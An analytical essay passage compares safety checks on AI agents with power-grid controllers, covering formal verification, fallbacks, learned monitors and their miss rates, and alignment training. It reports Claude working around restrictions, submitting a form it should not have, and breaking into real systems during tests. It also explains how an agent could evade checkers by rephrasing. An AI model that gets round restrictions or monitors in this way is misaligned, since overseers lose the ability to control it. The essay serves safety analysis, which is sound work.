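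A check that refuses everything prevents every violation, so a count of prevented attacks means little without a count of the harmless actions blocked and the tasks left unfinished. The last two can be very different. Suppose a check wrongly blocks 2 per cent of harmless tool calls, independently of each other. The chance that a harmless task of $n$ calls meets at least one wrongful block is

$$1 - 0.98^n$$

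which is 45 per cent for a task of 30 calls. The table gives the result for other values.

| Harmless calls blocked | Task of 10 calls | Task of 30 calls | Task of 100 calls |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 18% | 45% | 87% |
| 0.5% | 5% | 14% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 1% | 3% | 10% |

In practice, blocked actions probably cluster within tasks, since a task that needs a forbidden folder will trigger the same rule repeatedly. Blocks would then affect fewer tasks than the table suggests. Even so, a check that rarely interrupts short benchmark tasks could interrupt many long ones.

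A wrongful veto does less harm in grid control than in a software task. If a check blocks a harmless switching action, the grid usually carries on and the policy can propose something else five minutes later. A software task may be impossible to finish without the blocked step. Designers who see many interruptions will be tempted to loosen the rules, but they can see the harm this does only if they record the actions that were wrongly allowed.

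### What a no-crash proof covers

Some useful rules cover everything a program might do, such as "This library must not crash, whatever file it receives." Testing can't prove that the library follows this rule. At 10,000 inputs a second, ten years of testing covers about 3 trillion inputs, but there are about 281 trillion possible six-byte files.

Formal verification replaces tests with a mathematical proof that a computer checks. It used to take years of expert work. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes how Claude, its language model, proved security properties of compiled code from 123 open-source libraries. Anthropic worked with a partner, Theorem, on the project. The work took a few weeks and produced proofs for 239 entry points, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test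 Entry Points* (2026).

Each entry point is an existing fuzz test, a small program that passes arbitrary data to a library so that developers can try random inputs and look for crashes. Anthropic turned the test's expected outcome into a theorem. For a test program $P$,

$$\forall x:\quad |x| < 64\ \text{MB} \;\Rightarrow\; P(x)\ \text{exits normally}$$

where a normal exit means no crash, no memory-safety error and no failed assertion. (An assertion is a condition that the programmer wrote into the code and that should always be true.) The theorem is about a model of the computer. In that model, $P$ is a single-threaded program with all its libraries built in, compiled for RISC-V processors, and it runs on a simplified Linux with a fixed amount of memory.

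For a hypothetical image library with a fuzz test that opens a picture, the proof covers the code that the test uses to open pictures, for every file under 64 megabytes. It doesn't cover the function that saves pictures, the library compiled for an Intel processor, or a program that opens several pictures at once on different threads. If Claude had to patch a bug before the proof succeeded, the proof applies only to the patched code.

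A library that opened every picture upside down would also satisfy the theorem, unless an assertion in the test caught it. Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) covers such errors, where software breaks the implicit rules for how it should work. These bugs rarely cause the failures that automated tools detect. Anthropic tried four ways of finding them with language models, and the simplest worked best. Searching for them is useful, but it doesn't guarantee that none remain.

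No one has to trust Claude to rely on the no-crash proofs, because a small program, the kernel of the proof assistant Rocq, checks every step. Kleppmann (2025), in *Prediction*, argues that this makes proof writing an ideal job for language models, since the checker rejects invalid proofs and the model has to try again. A power-flow check on a grid controller works similarly, but the kernel can check exactly because it verifies logic.

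The weak points are the model of the computer and the specification. Part of the gap between the model and real computers is already closing. Eight days after Anthropic's announcement, *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification* (Leip, 2026) presented a proof covering a complete Linux program on x86, the processor type that most servers and many personal computers use. The proof is about the compiled program, so a bug in the compiler can't invalidate it.

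Specifications are harder to automate than proofs. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, observe that as proofs become easier to produce, the main difficulty becomes choosing what to prove and under which assumptions. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in that conclusion, but a project on Python supports it. Python has no precise written definition, so in practice its rules are whatever its standard implementation, CPython, does. Andrews and Zhang (2026), in *Formalizing CPython*, had AI agents translate CPython's functions into Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs, and test each translation against real Python on tens of thousands of inputs. So far 4,071 functions have passed review by a second agent, and the translations cover about 16 per cent of CPython. Stating exactly what each function does also led to 418 bug reports.

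CaMeL's privileged model writes its programs in a restricted version of Python. *Operationalizing CaMeL* argues that Python's flexibility makes these programs hard to analyse before they run, and recommends a simpler language with bounded loops and explicit conditions. Such a language would probably also make it easier to prove that the interpreter enforces its policy.

Proofs that take little effort to produce also make new rules possible for agents that write code. A company could refuse any change to its image library unless the agent supplies a proof that the changed library can't crash. In *AgentSpec*'s terms, the trigger is the agent submitting a change, the condition is that the proof checker's kernel finds no valid proof, and the enforcement is to reject the change. People would have to write the theorem and keep the agent from altering it. Such a rule would cover only the code the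 agent produces, not its other decisions, and for many harms there is no theorem whose proof would rule them out.

### When stopping is unsafe

When a check blocks a request, the simplest fallback is to stop. This is safer for many software tasks than for a grid after an outage, where an overload can build up while the agent does nothing. If the purchasing assistant stops before making a payment, someone can deal with the invoice tomorrow. An agent that only reads documents and writes drafts can stop at any point.

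Other tasks can do harm if they are stopped partway through. Suppose an agent has to replace the password that 12 company services use to reach a database. It changes the password in the database first and then updates the services one by one. After six updates, the check blocks the seventh because the service's settings are in a folder the agent may not write to. The block is correct under the rule, but stopping now leaves six services unable to reach their data. If the agent asks an administrator for help at midnight and the administrator reads the request at nine the next morning, those services stay cut off for at least nine hours.

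Changing the order of the steps avoids the problem. If the database can accept two passwords at once, the agent adds the new one, updates the services, and removes the old one only when all 12 are using the new one. If the agent is then blocked at the seventh service, all 12 keep running. This is the software version of staying inside the safe set, where stopping is the backup and must work from every state. A check based on this principle would allow a step only if the task could safely stop after it, so it would block the agent from removing the old password early.

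Some systems make this easier by treating a group of changes as a single transaction, which either completes or changes nothing. That works for records in one database, but not for an email that someone has already read. When a step can't be undone, it would help to find out before the task begins whether the check will block any part of it. A program written in the simpler language that *Operationalizing CaMeL* recommends might allow that, since the check could examine every planned step in advance, though some values would be unknown until the program ran.

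*AgentSpec* applies the same form of rule to agents that run code, to robots and to self-driving cars, but a single fallback would not suit all of them. Halting a program may delay its work by a few minutes, but stopping a car in the fast lane of a motorway can cause the accident the rule was meant to prevent. The car needs a fallback that steers it to the hard shoulder.

Whether asking a person works also depends on how often the agent asks. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 tool calls a day, of which two are harmful, and the check flags both along with 2 per cent of the rest. The manager receives about 22 questions a day and should approve about 20 of them. After a few weeks, the manager may well approve the harmful ones without reading them closely. RTE's alarm competition used an attention budget to prevent this, but an office agent has no such limit unless someone designs one.

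All these fallbacks assume that an agent stops when it meets a restriction. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes cases in which Claude worked around a restriction instead, and others in which it submitted a sensitive form on a real website when it should not have. Anthropic says the cases it has identified had minimal real-world impact. The report doesn't establish how common this behaviour is, but it shows that the assumption can fail in ordinary use, without an attacker.

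When a check vetoes a grid policy's action, the policy can only propose another action to the same check. A language-model agent receives the refusal as text, which influences its next request, and that request may use a different tool. A rule on one tool can therefore fail if the agent can get the same result through another tool with a weaker rule. One response is to remove every tool that lacks an adequate rule. *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic did something similar after these cases by cutting live web access for its internal evaluations. Many evaluations can run without the live web, but a purchasing assistant needs it to compare suppliers' current prices.

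## Constraints that cannot be written as equations

A program can check a payment limit because the request includes the amount. Suppose the purchasing assistant also writes to suppliers, and its owner wants it never to deceive or manipulate anyone or help anyone cause harm. An email has no comparable field for how deceptive it is. Whether the grid's methods are still useful depends on which properties of a line limit made them work.

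### A line limit and three harder rules

| | Line limit | Do not deceive | Do not manipulate | Do not help someone cause harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Is there an exact definition of a violation? | Yes, loading above 1 | For false statements, but not for misleading true ones | No agreed boundary with persuasion | Only for harms that someone has listed |
| Can anyone measure the relevant state? | Yes, with sensors | The facts often, beliefs hardly ever | No, it is in another person's mind | Rarely, because it includes the asker's intentions |
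| Can a model predict the consequences? | Yes, with power flow | Sometimes | Poorly | Poorly, because other people act in between |
| Is there a safe default? | Not always, for example after an outage | Usually, declining to answer | Usually, giving facts without urging anything | Usually, refusing, except in an emergency |
| Does it help the agent to anticipate the check? | Only where the model is wrong | Yes | Yes | Yes, and it helps the user too |

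The first difficulty is defining the constraint. Suppose a supplier asks a company's assistant whether the company is talking to the supplier's competitors. It is, but the assistant replies, truthfully, that everyone was very happy with the last delivery. A rule against false statements would allow this reply. A rule against leaving people with false beliefs would forbid it, but would also stop the assistant from keeping a bid confidential. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) calls "harm" a vague term because people disagree about whether some cases count, and describes a similar problem with requiring a system never to lie. A designer could instead forbid advice that the system "believes" to be harmful, but nobody has a reliable way to extract beliefs from a neural network.

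An outside check can still enforce a narrower rule, such as "every price and date in an email must match the company's records", as strictly as it enforces a line limit. But an assistant trained to win good terms may learn to write misleading emails in which every price is right. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss this as Goodhart's law, in which a measure that tracks harm well in ordinary use can stop tracking it once a system optimises against it. Outside checks therefore still enforce the written rule better than training does, but how well that prevents harm depends on how hard the agent optimises against the rule.

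Training does no better than a check when the relevant state can't be measured. A hospital pharmacist and a poisoner might send identical questions about the lethal dose of a heart drug. A check that reads only the question has to treat them alike, and so does a model with excellent values, because it reads the same words. Another measurement would help, such as a login that only licensed pharmacists have, just as adding a sensor to a power line would help a grid controller.

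Prediction fails more gradually. No model predicts people precisely, so Dalrymple and colleagues suggest listing everything a person might do and requiring the system to be safe in every case, much as a shield treats its surroundings. This is sensible for a pedestrian, whose speed is limited. But the reader of an email can do almost anything with it, including using an accurate delivery schedule to plan a robbery. A check that allowed for every reaction would reject nearly every email, just as the corridor's check rejected every plan once its margin exceeded the line's capacity. The lesson about models therefore applies more strongly to people, because a model broad enough to be correct about them supports a guarantee only for an agent that says almost nothing.

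A safe default is easier to find for the three rules than for the grid. Doing nothing after an outage can allow a cascade, but an assistant can decline to answer at any moment, and usually the worst result is a delay. However, someone asking for the antidote to a poison needs an answer, and a refusal can also reveal information. If the assistant says "no" when there are no rival bids and declines to comment when there are, suppliers will soon learn what the refusal means, so it has to decline in both cases. The fallback lesson still carries over well, because refusing doesn't require a definition of harm, although something has to trigger the refusal.

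Agents and grids differ most on the last point. A theorem about a shield covers every policy, including a hostile one that has read the shield's code, so anticipating the check helps only where the shield's model is wrong. A check based on examples or judgement has no such protection, because an agent can learn which phrasings pass. Anticipation also makes test results less reliable, since an agent that recognises a test may behave differently during it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, may be more common than the company believes. On the microgrid, a hundred days without a violation were at least some evidence about the next day, because testing doesn't affect the weather.

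### The case for extending the grid's approach

Dalrymple and colleagues accept most of these difficulties and argue for mathematical guarantees anyway. Their proposal, guaranteed safe AI, has three parts. A world model describes how the system's outputs affect the world, including what is uncertain. A safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier proves that the system meets the specification according to the world model, or bounds the probability that it does not. In the town's corridor, the three parts are the power-flow equations, the rule that loading must not exceed 1, and the search for safe states.

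They argue that tests alone can't justify high confidence in a powerful system, because testers may miss a serious failure and the system may behave differently once deployed. As a historical example, they cite bridges built in the 1870s, about a quarter of which collapsed within the decade. Better theory later brought the failure rate below 0.4 per cent per decade.

The paper grades each part by how much safety it would provide. The grades for world models range from having no model, to a trained black-box simulator, to a model formally derived from the laws of physics. Specifications range from the intuitions of human judges to a complete encoding of everything people might want. The proposal is therefore less all-or-nothing than its name suggests, and a designer can mix grades, for example by combining a strict model of the sensors with a loose model of the people.

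One of its suggestions is to specify the behaviour of the whole system instead of each part, which seems especially useful for rules that are hard to define. Nobody can formally define what a pedestrian looks like to a camera, but "the car does not hit anyone" is much easier to state. Similarly, nobody can define every answer that would help a bioterrorist, but a laboratory can require that its DNA synthesiser never produce a listed pathogen. The check then applies to the synthesiser instead of the conversation, so a violation can be defined. Dalrymple and colleagues include such synthesisers among the near-term uses that need no complex specification. This approach doesn't help with deception, because the harm is done as soon as someone believes the email, and there is no later machine to check.

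They answer the objection that the world is too complex to model in three ways. The first is that a model can include its own uncertainty. If it is wrong with probability at most $\epsilon$ at each step, a policy proved safe for $n$ steps is really safe with probability at least

$$(1-\epsilon)^n$$

This is honest, but the guarantee may be weak. With $\epsilon = 0.001$ and a task of 1,000 steps, it is 37 per cent.

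They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would itself show that accurate world models are possible. That seems too quick, because an agent can cause a blackout by predicting one sequence of events well, while proving that it will never cause one takes a model that covers every sequence and that people can audit. Their remaining, stronger reply is that every approach to safety relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model at least makes them explicit.

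Power grids are among the proposal's best cases. In the scheme described in *How AI Can Prevent Blackouts* (Dalrymple, 2025), engineers would turn requirements such as "never let voltage drop below X" into equations. An AI system would produce a controller and a proof that the controller satisfies those equations, and a separate program would check the proof before anyone deployed the controller. The proof is valid only while the real grid matches the model, so monitoring would test whether it still does.

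The article appeared in June 2025, five weeks after the Iberian blackout and before investigators had explained it. The blackout began with too much voltage, so a proof about the example requirement would not have covered it. An upper limit is easy to add once somebody thinks of it. The wrong protection settings NERC found in its survey are harder to deal with, because monitoring might show no mismatch until the plants disconnect during a disturbance. Even where the equations exist, the guarantee depends on equipment records that nobody has checked.

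### What happened to Safeguarded AI

The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has funded the idea since mid-2024 through a £59 million programme called Safeguarded AI, which Dalrymple led at first. The programme aimed to show that advanced AI could run systems such as energy grids under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should affect the world only through a "gatekeeper", a verified check on its outputs.

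In November 2025 the programme dropped a competition to fund a team that would train specialised AI for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models were improving so quickly that they would probably acquire most of the needed skills anyway, and that the competition would most likely have had no winner. The £18 million set aside for machine learning went into tools for writing and checking formal models. The programme's page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, adds that a planned second round of projects on physical systems will not go ahead and that the applications now focus on cybersecurity.

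Nora Ammann is the new director, and Dalrymple has become an adviser. Ammann writes in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's revised thesis of May 2026, that timely international agreement on a gatekeeper has become less likely. The programme runs until the end of 2027. Grid balancing is still on its list of possible uses, but ARIA's *Funded projects* shows that funding is open for cybersecurity and that several projects in the theory strand have already closed.

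ARIA says it moved the programme from physical systems to software, where a model can be exact, because AI advanced faster than planned, the need for secure software became urgent, and software gives quicker feedback. These reasons don't include a failure of world models, so the change is weak evidence about whether the original aim was achievable. But it means the best-funded attempt to deploy AI on physical systems under such guarantees will probably end without a large demonstration on a grid.

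Like Tolmach and Klaus, Ammann expects that as proofs become easy to produce, the difficulty will shift to the specifications and the assumptions around them. The programme funds research on helping people audit these, for example with tools that search for edge cases and hidden assumptions. It also funds research on how the people affected by a specification should have a say in it.

### Objections and replies

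Critics think the missing models are much further off than the missing proofs. Dalrymple and colleagues propose, as a more ambitious example, an AI that verifies whether the risk from any given DNA sequence stays below a bound. Because the sequence may be new, the verifier could not rely on a list of known pathogens and would need to predict what an unfamiliar organism does inside a human body. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one deliberately simplified cell, and a human body has about 36 trillion ordinary ones. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, makes the same argument and adds that the function of about 40 per cent of human RNA is unknown.

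A different objection applies even when everything is software. A programmer can prove that a program never crashes or leaks a password, because those are properties of the program. A proof that it never harms any other system on the internet would need a model of every such system, including its unknown bugs, because a series of ordinary requests could trigger a bug in a stranger's database. "Do not help someone cause harm" poses the same problem because it covers everything the agent's output might affect, whereas a line limit covers a fixed list of lines that the operator owns.

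Advocates reply that engineers don't need to verify arbitrary systems because they can design new ones to be verifiable. If the database comes with a proof that no sequence of requests can corrupt it, the agent's intentions matter less. *Provably Safe AI*, another FAR.AI talk, applies a similar idea to AI itself. In a toy example, an automated method converted a neural network that had learned to add into ordinary code, and a proof showed that the code adds any numbers correctly. The talk recommends making the most general AI systems illegal unless they have quantitative safety bounds, as with medicines.

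Redesigning the target is a good way to protect databases, locks and DNA synthesisers, but older systems would remain exposed for years during the transition. Redesign also offers little protection against deception and manipulation, where the target is a person. Even with a redesigned synthesiser, a buyer could check every step of the proof and still not know whether the machine they received matches the one the proof describes. Ammann lists this among the programme's open problems.

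AI has recently made proofs much easier to produce, as advocates of formal verification predicted. But this does not answer the critics' main objection, that nobody can supply the model and the specification a proof needs. *Formal Verification is Overrated* supports verified software but argues that it cannot replace other work on AI safety, partly because a company that gave up generally capable AI for it would lose to its competitors. On present evidence, that position looks about right.

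### Models that learn how the world works

If people can't write the world model, a machine may be able to learn it from data. Google's cooling controller learned one for a building, and researchers now train much larger models to predict what an action will do in a street or a warehouse. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reviews 163 works on the subject and concludes that accurate predictions alone don't make such a model safe to rely on.

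One reason is that a planner searches for the action with the best predicted result, which favours actions whose results the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose 20 possible plans each carry a 10 per cent risk of harm, and a model predicts 5 per cent for half of them and 15 per cent for the other half. The predictions are right on average, but a planner that picks the lowest predicted risk will always choose a plan whose actual risk is twice the prediction.

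Average accuracy also counts errors the same way whether or not they matter. Wang and colleagues call an error "decision-critical" if it changes which plans count as safe, how they rank or which one the system chooses. For example, two models might predict hourly demand to determine whether the town's corridor can manage with two lines, which together carry 160 megawatts. Demand stays below 140 except in one evening hour, when it reaches 165. The first model always predicts 8 megawatts too much, but its predictions lead to the right decision every hour. The second is perfect except in the evening hour, when it predicts 158 and the two lines are overloaded. The second model has the lower average error, 0.3 megawatts compared with 8, even though only its predictions lead to an unsafe decision.

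To find such errors, a tester has to trace a prediction through the decision to the result. Wang and colleagues report that few studies do this. They also warn that a model trained on the same data as the policy it evaluates may have the same blind spots. They ask for recoverability as well as accuracy, meaning that there is a feasible way to return to an acceptable state in time. The power-grid literature makes the same argument for a good fallback.

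In *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably Beyond Static Environments*, Delgrange (2026) agrees that the assumptions behind shields fail in open-ended settings and proposes that agents learn models that a verifier can analyse. The model would keep track of where it is reliable. In the paper's example, a warehouse robot finds a shortcut that it has rarely used. The model predicts no collisions, but only because the robot has never encountered the forklifts there, so the verifier should mark the route as uncertified. This is a sensible way to handle missing data, and better than a safety margin based on past errors, which would be small on a route the robot has rarely used.

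Delgrange's plan for entirely new situations is less convincing. When a corridor is blocked, a language model revises the specification and writes a small program describing the changed warehouse, and the verifier checks them against each other. If the language model leaves the forklifts out of the program and the workers out of the specification, the two will still agree and the verifier will miss both omissions. The paper sets out a research agenda and does not test the full loop, so it is unknown how often this would happen.

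### When another model does the checking

Companies that need a check now but have no specification use a learned checker, a trained model that scores how likely a proposed action or message is to break a rule. A program blocks everything that scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more bad actions but also blocks more harmless ones. Training the checker requires examples of violations, which people can often supply even when they can't define the rule.

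The error rates of a checker for deception are hard to measure. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, studied the risk from AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI use internally in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). According to a summary of that study, URIBurner's *AI Safety Assessment* (2026), the monitors on these agents caught more than 80 per cent of bad behaviour in artificial scenarios, but that rate may not carry over to real use. Wrong line data raised the miss rate of Hoppe and colleagues' grid classifier about thirtyfold, and they could measure the change because power flow calculations gave them the right answers. For deception the only reference is human judgement, so a "1 per cent miss rate" means that the checker passed 1 per cent of the cases that human labellers had called deceptive.

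Even a very good rate wears thin with repetition. If a checker misses 1 per cent of bad actions, and an agent makes 100 bad attempts that are independent of one another, the chance that at least one gets through is

$$1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 0.63$$

If the miss rate is 20 per cent, the worst that "more than 80 per cent" allows, the chance of at least one miss in ten attempts is 89 per cent.

Real attempts are not independent, and the dependence can lower or raise the chance that at least one succeeds. If an agent sends the same deceptive email to 100 suppliers, the checker will probably return the same result each time. The chance that any email gets through is then about 1 per cent, but if one does, they all do. An agent that learns from refusals has a better chance. If one of 100 possible phrasings passes and the agent never repeats one that failed, it is certain to succeed within 100 tries.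 The 1 per cent rate also doesn't stay fixed, because testers measured it on examples that nobody had adapted to this checker. If adapted attempts pass 5 per cent of the time, the chance that at least one of 100 independent attempts succeeds is 99.4 per cent.

Adding a second checker helps less than multiplying the two miss rates suggests, because checkers can fail together, just as layers of protection on a grid can. If a kind of bad action appears in neither checker's training data, both will probably miss it.

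A search of Anthropic's own records failed in this clustered way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes tests in which Claude was told it was in a simulation without internet access. A configuration mistake had left it online, and it broke into real systems. Anthropic had an AI agent search for affected transcripts, in a scan of about 141,000, and disclosed three incidents. The search had missed a whole set of transcripts with internet access, which included a fourth incident. Staff found the set while collecting files for METR. Anthropic then scanned 481 million transcripts, had Claude review the 9.2 million flagged in the first stage, and found no further incident as serious. That is reassuring, though a model reviewing transcripts from related models could have the same standard for acceptable behavior.

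As with fallbacks on the grid, the response to a detection may matter more than the miss rate. The 63 per cent figure assumes that the checker blocks each bad attempt it detects and lets the agent continue. If the first detected attempt suspends the agent instead, a bad action gets through only if the first attempt goes undetected, and the chance falls to 1 per cent with the same checker. Suspension is less effective against an outside attacker who can open a new account, and 100 copies of an agent that each make one attempt bring the chance back to 63 per cent. False alarms also disrupt harmless work. At a false-alarm rate of 0.5 per cent, an agent that takes 1,000 harmless actions a day would face suspension about five times a day.

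### What training in values adds

Exact and learned checks can only block bad actions, whereas training in values or preferences can also produce better ones and cover cases that nobody listed. Suppose the purchasing assistant finds that the manufacturer has recalled the cheapest smoke alarms on offer. No rule mentions recalls, the price is under the limit, and nothing in the order is deceptive, so the order passes every check. An assistant that has learned to care whether the alarms work will tell the manager. Such training has a large advantage for the rules about deception and manipulation, where most of the possible violations are unlisted.

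There is some evidence that such training works. In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, Evan Hubinger of Anthropic (evhub, 2025) judges most current language models "pretty well aligned", though he remains very worried about future ones. This is an informed insider's opinion, and measurements are scarce. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for testing whether a powerful system would try to undermine human control. Companies publish scores on alignment tests, but outsiders can't easily tell whether training improved the model's values or only taught it to do well on the tests.

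Different values can produce the same behaviour in training. An assistant that avoids deceiving people and one that avoids being caught will act identically wherever the trainers can detect deception, and more training of the same kind can't separate them. Dalrymple and colleagues note more generally that most sources of data about people's preferences fit more than one set of preferences, however much data there is. The two assistants behave differently only where nobody can check, which is where the owner was relying on the assistant's values. Training also guarantees nothing about the next action, just like the penalty method on a grid.

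The two approaches can interfere with each other when used together. Yun and colleagues trained a quadrotor behind a safety layer, and without the layer it flew through the ceiling every time. Similarly, if a checker silently corrects every deceptive email during training, the assistant may never learn to write honest ones. If the trainers punish the assistant for each detection, it may learn to evade the checker. Keeping at least one checker out of training and using it only for measurement would avoid both effects, but the assistant would be slightly worse.

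### What keeps the risk low at present

On a grid, researchers can remove the fallback or the network and count the failures. Nobody can do that with a company's defences against its own most capable models, so the company can only argue about which defence prevents failures. Anthropic's *Risk Report* claims that the company's models are unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably prevent a catastrophe in most of the remaining cases. Its weakest claim is about a model that is secretly misaligned in all situations, for which it calls successful mitigation only "somewhat likely".

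Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, assessed this argument for METR. Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low as of July 2026, but more because the models' capabilities were limited than because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version, they thought its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. The review was fairly brief and relied only on the company's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed it, but METR says the company removed nothing and the conclusions did not change.

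The equivalent in the corridor is a day when the town draws only 70 megawatts. A single line can carry all of it, so a controller may open either or both of the other two without overloading anything. After a year of such days, any policy, check or fallback would have a perfect record, even one that would fail on the first evening at 180 megawatts, because low demand had prevented the overloads. Limited capability protects a language-model agent's record in the same way, but demand on a grid falls again every night, while the capabilities of these models have only risen.
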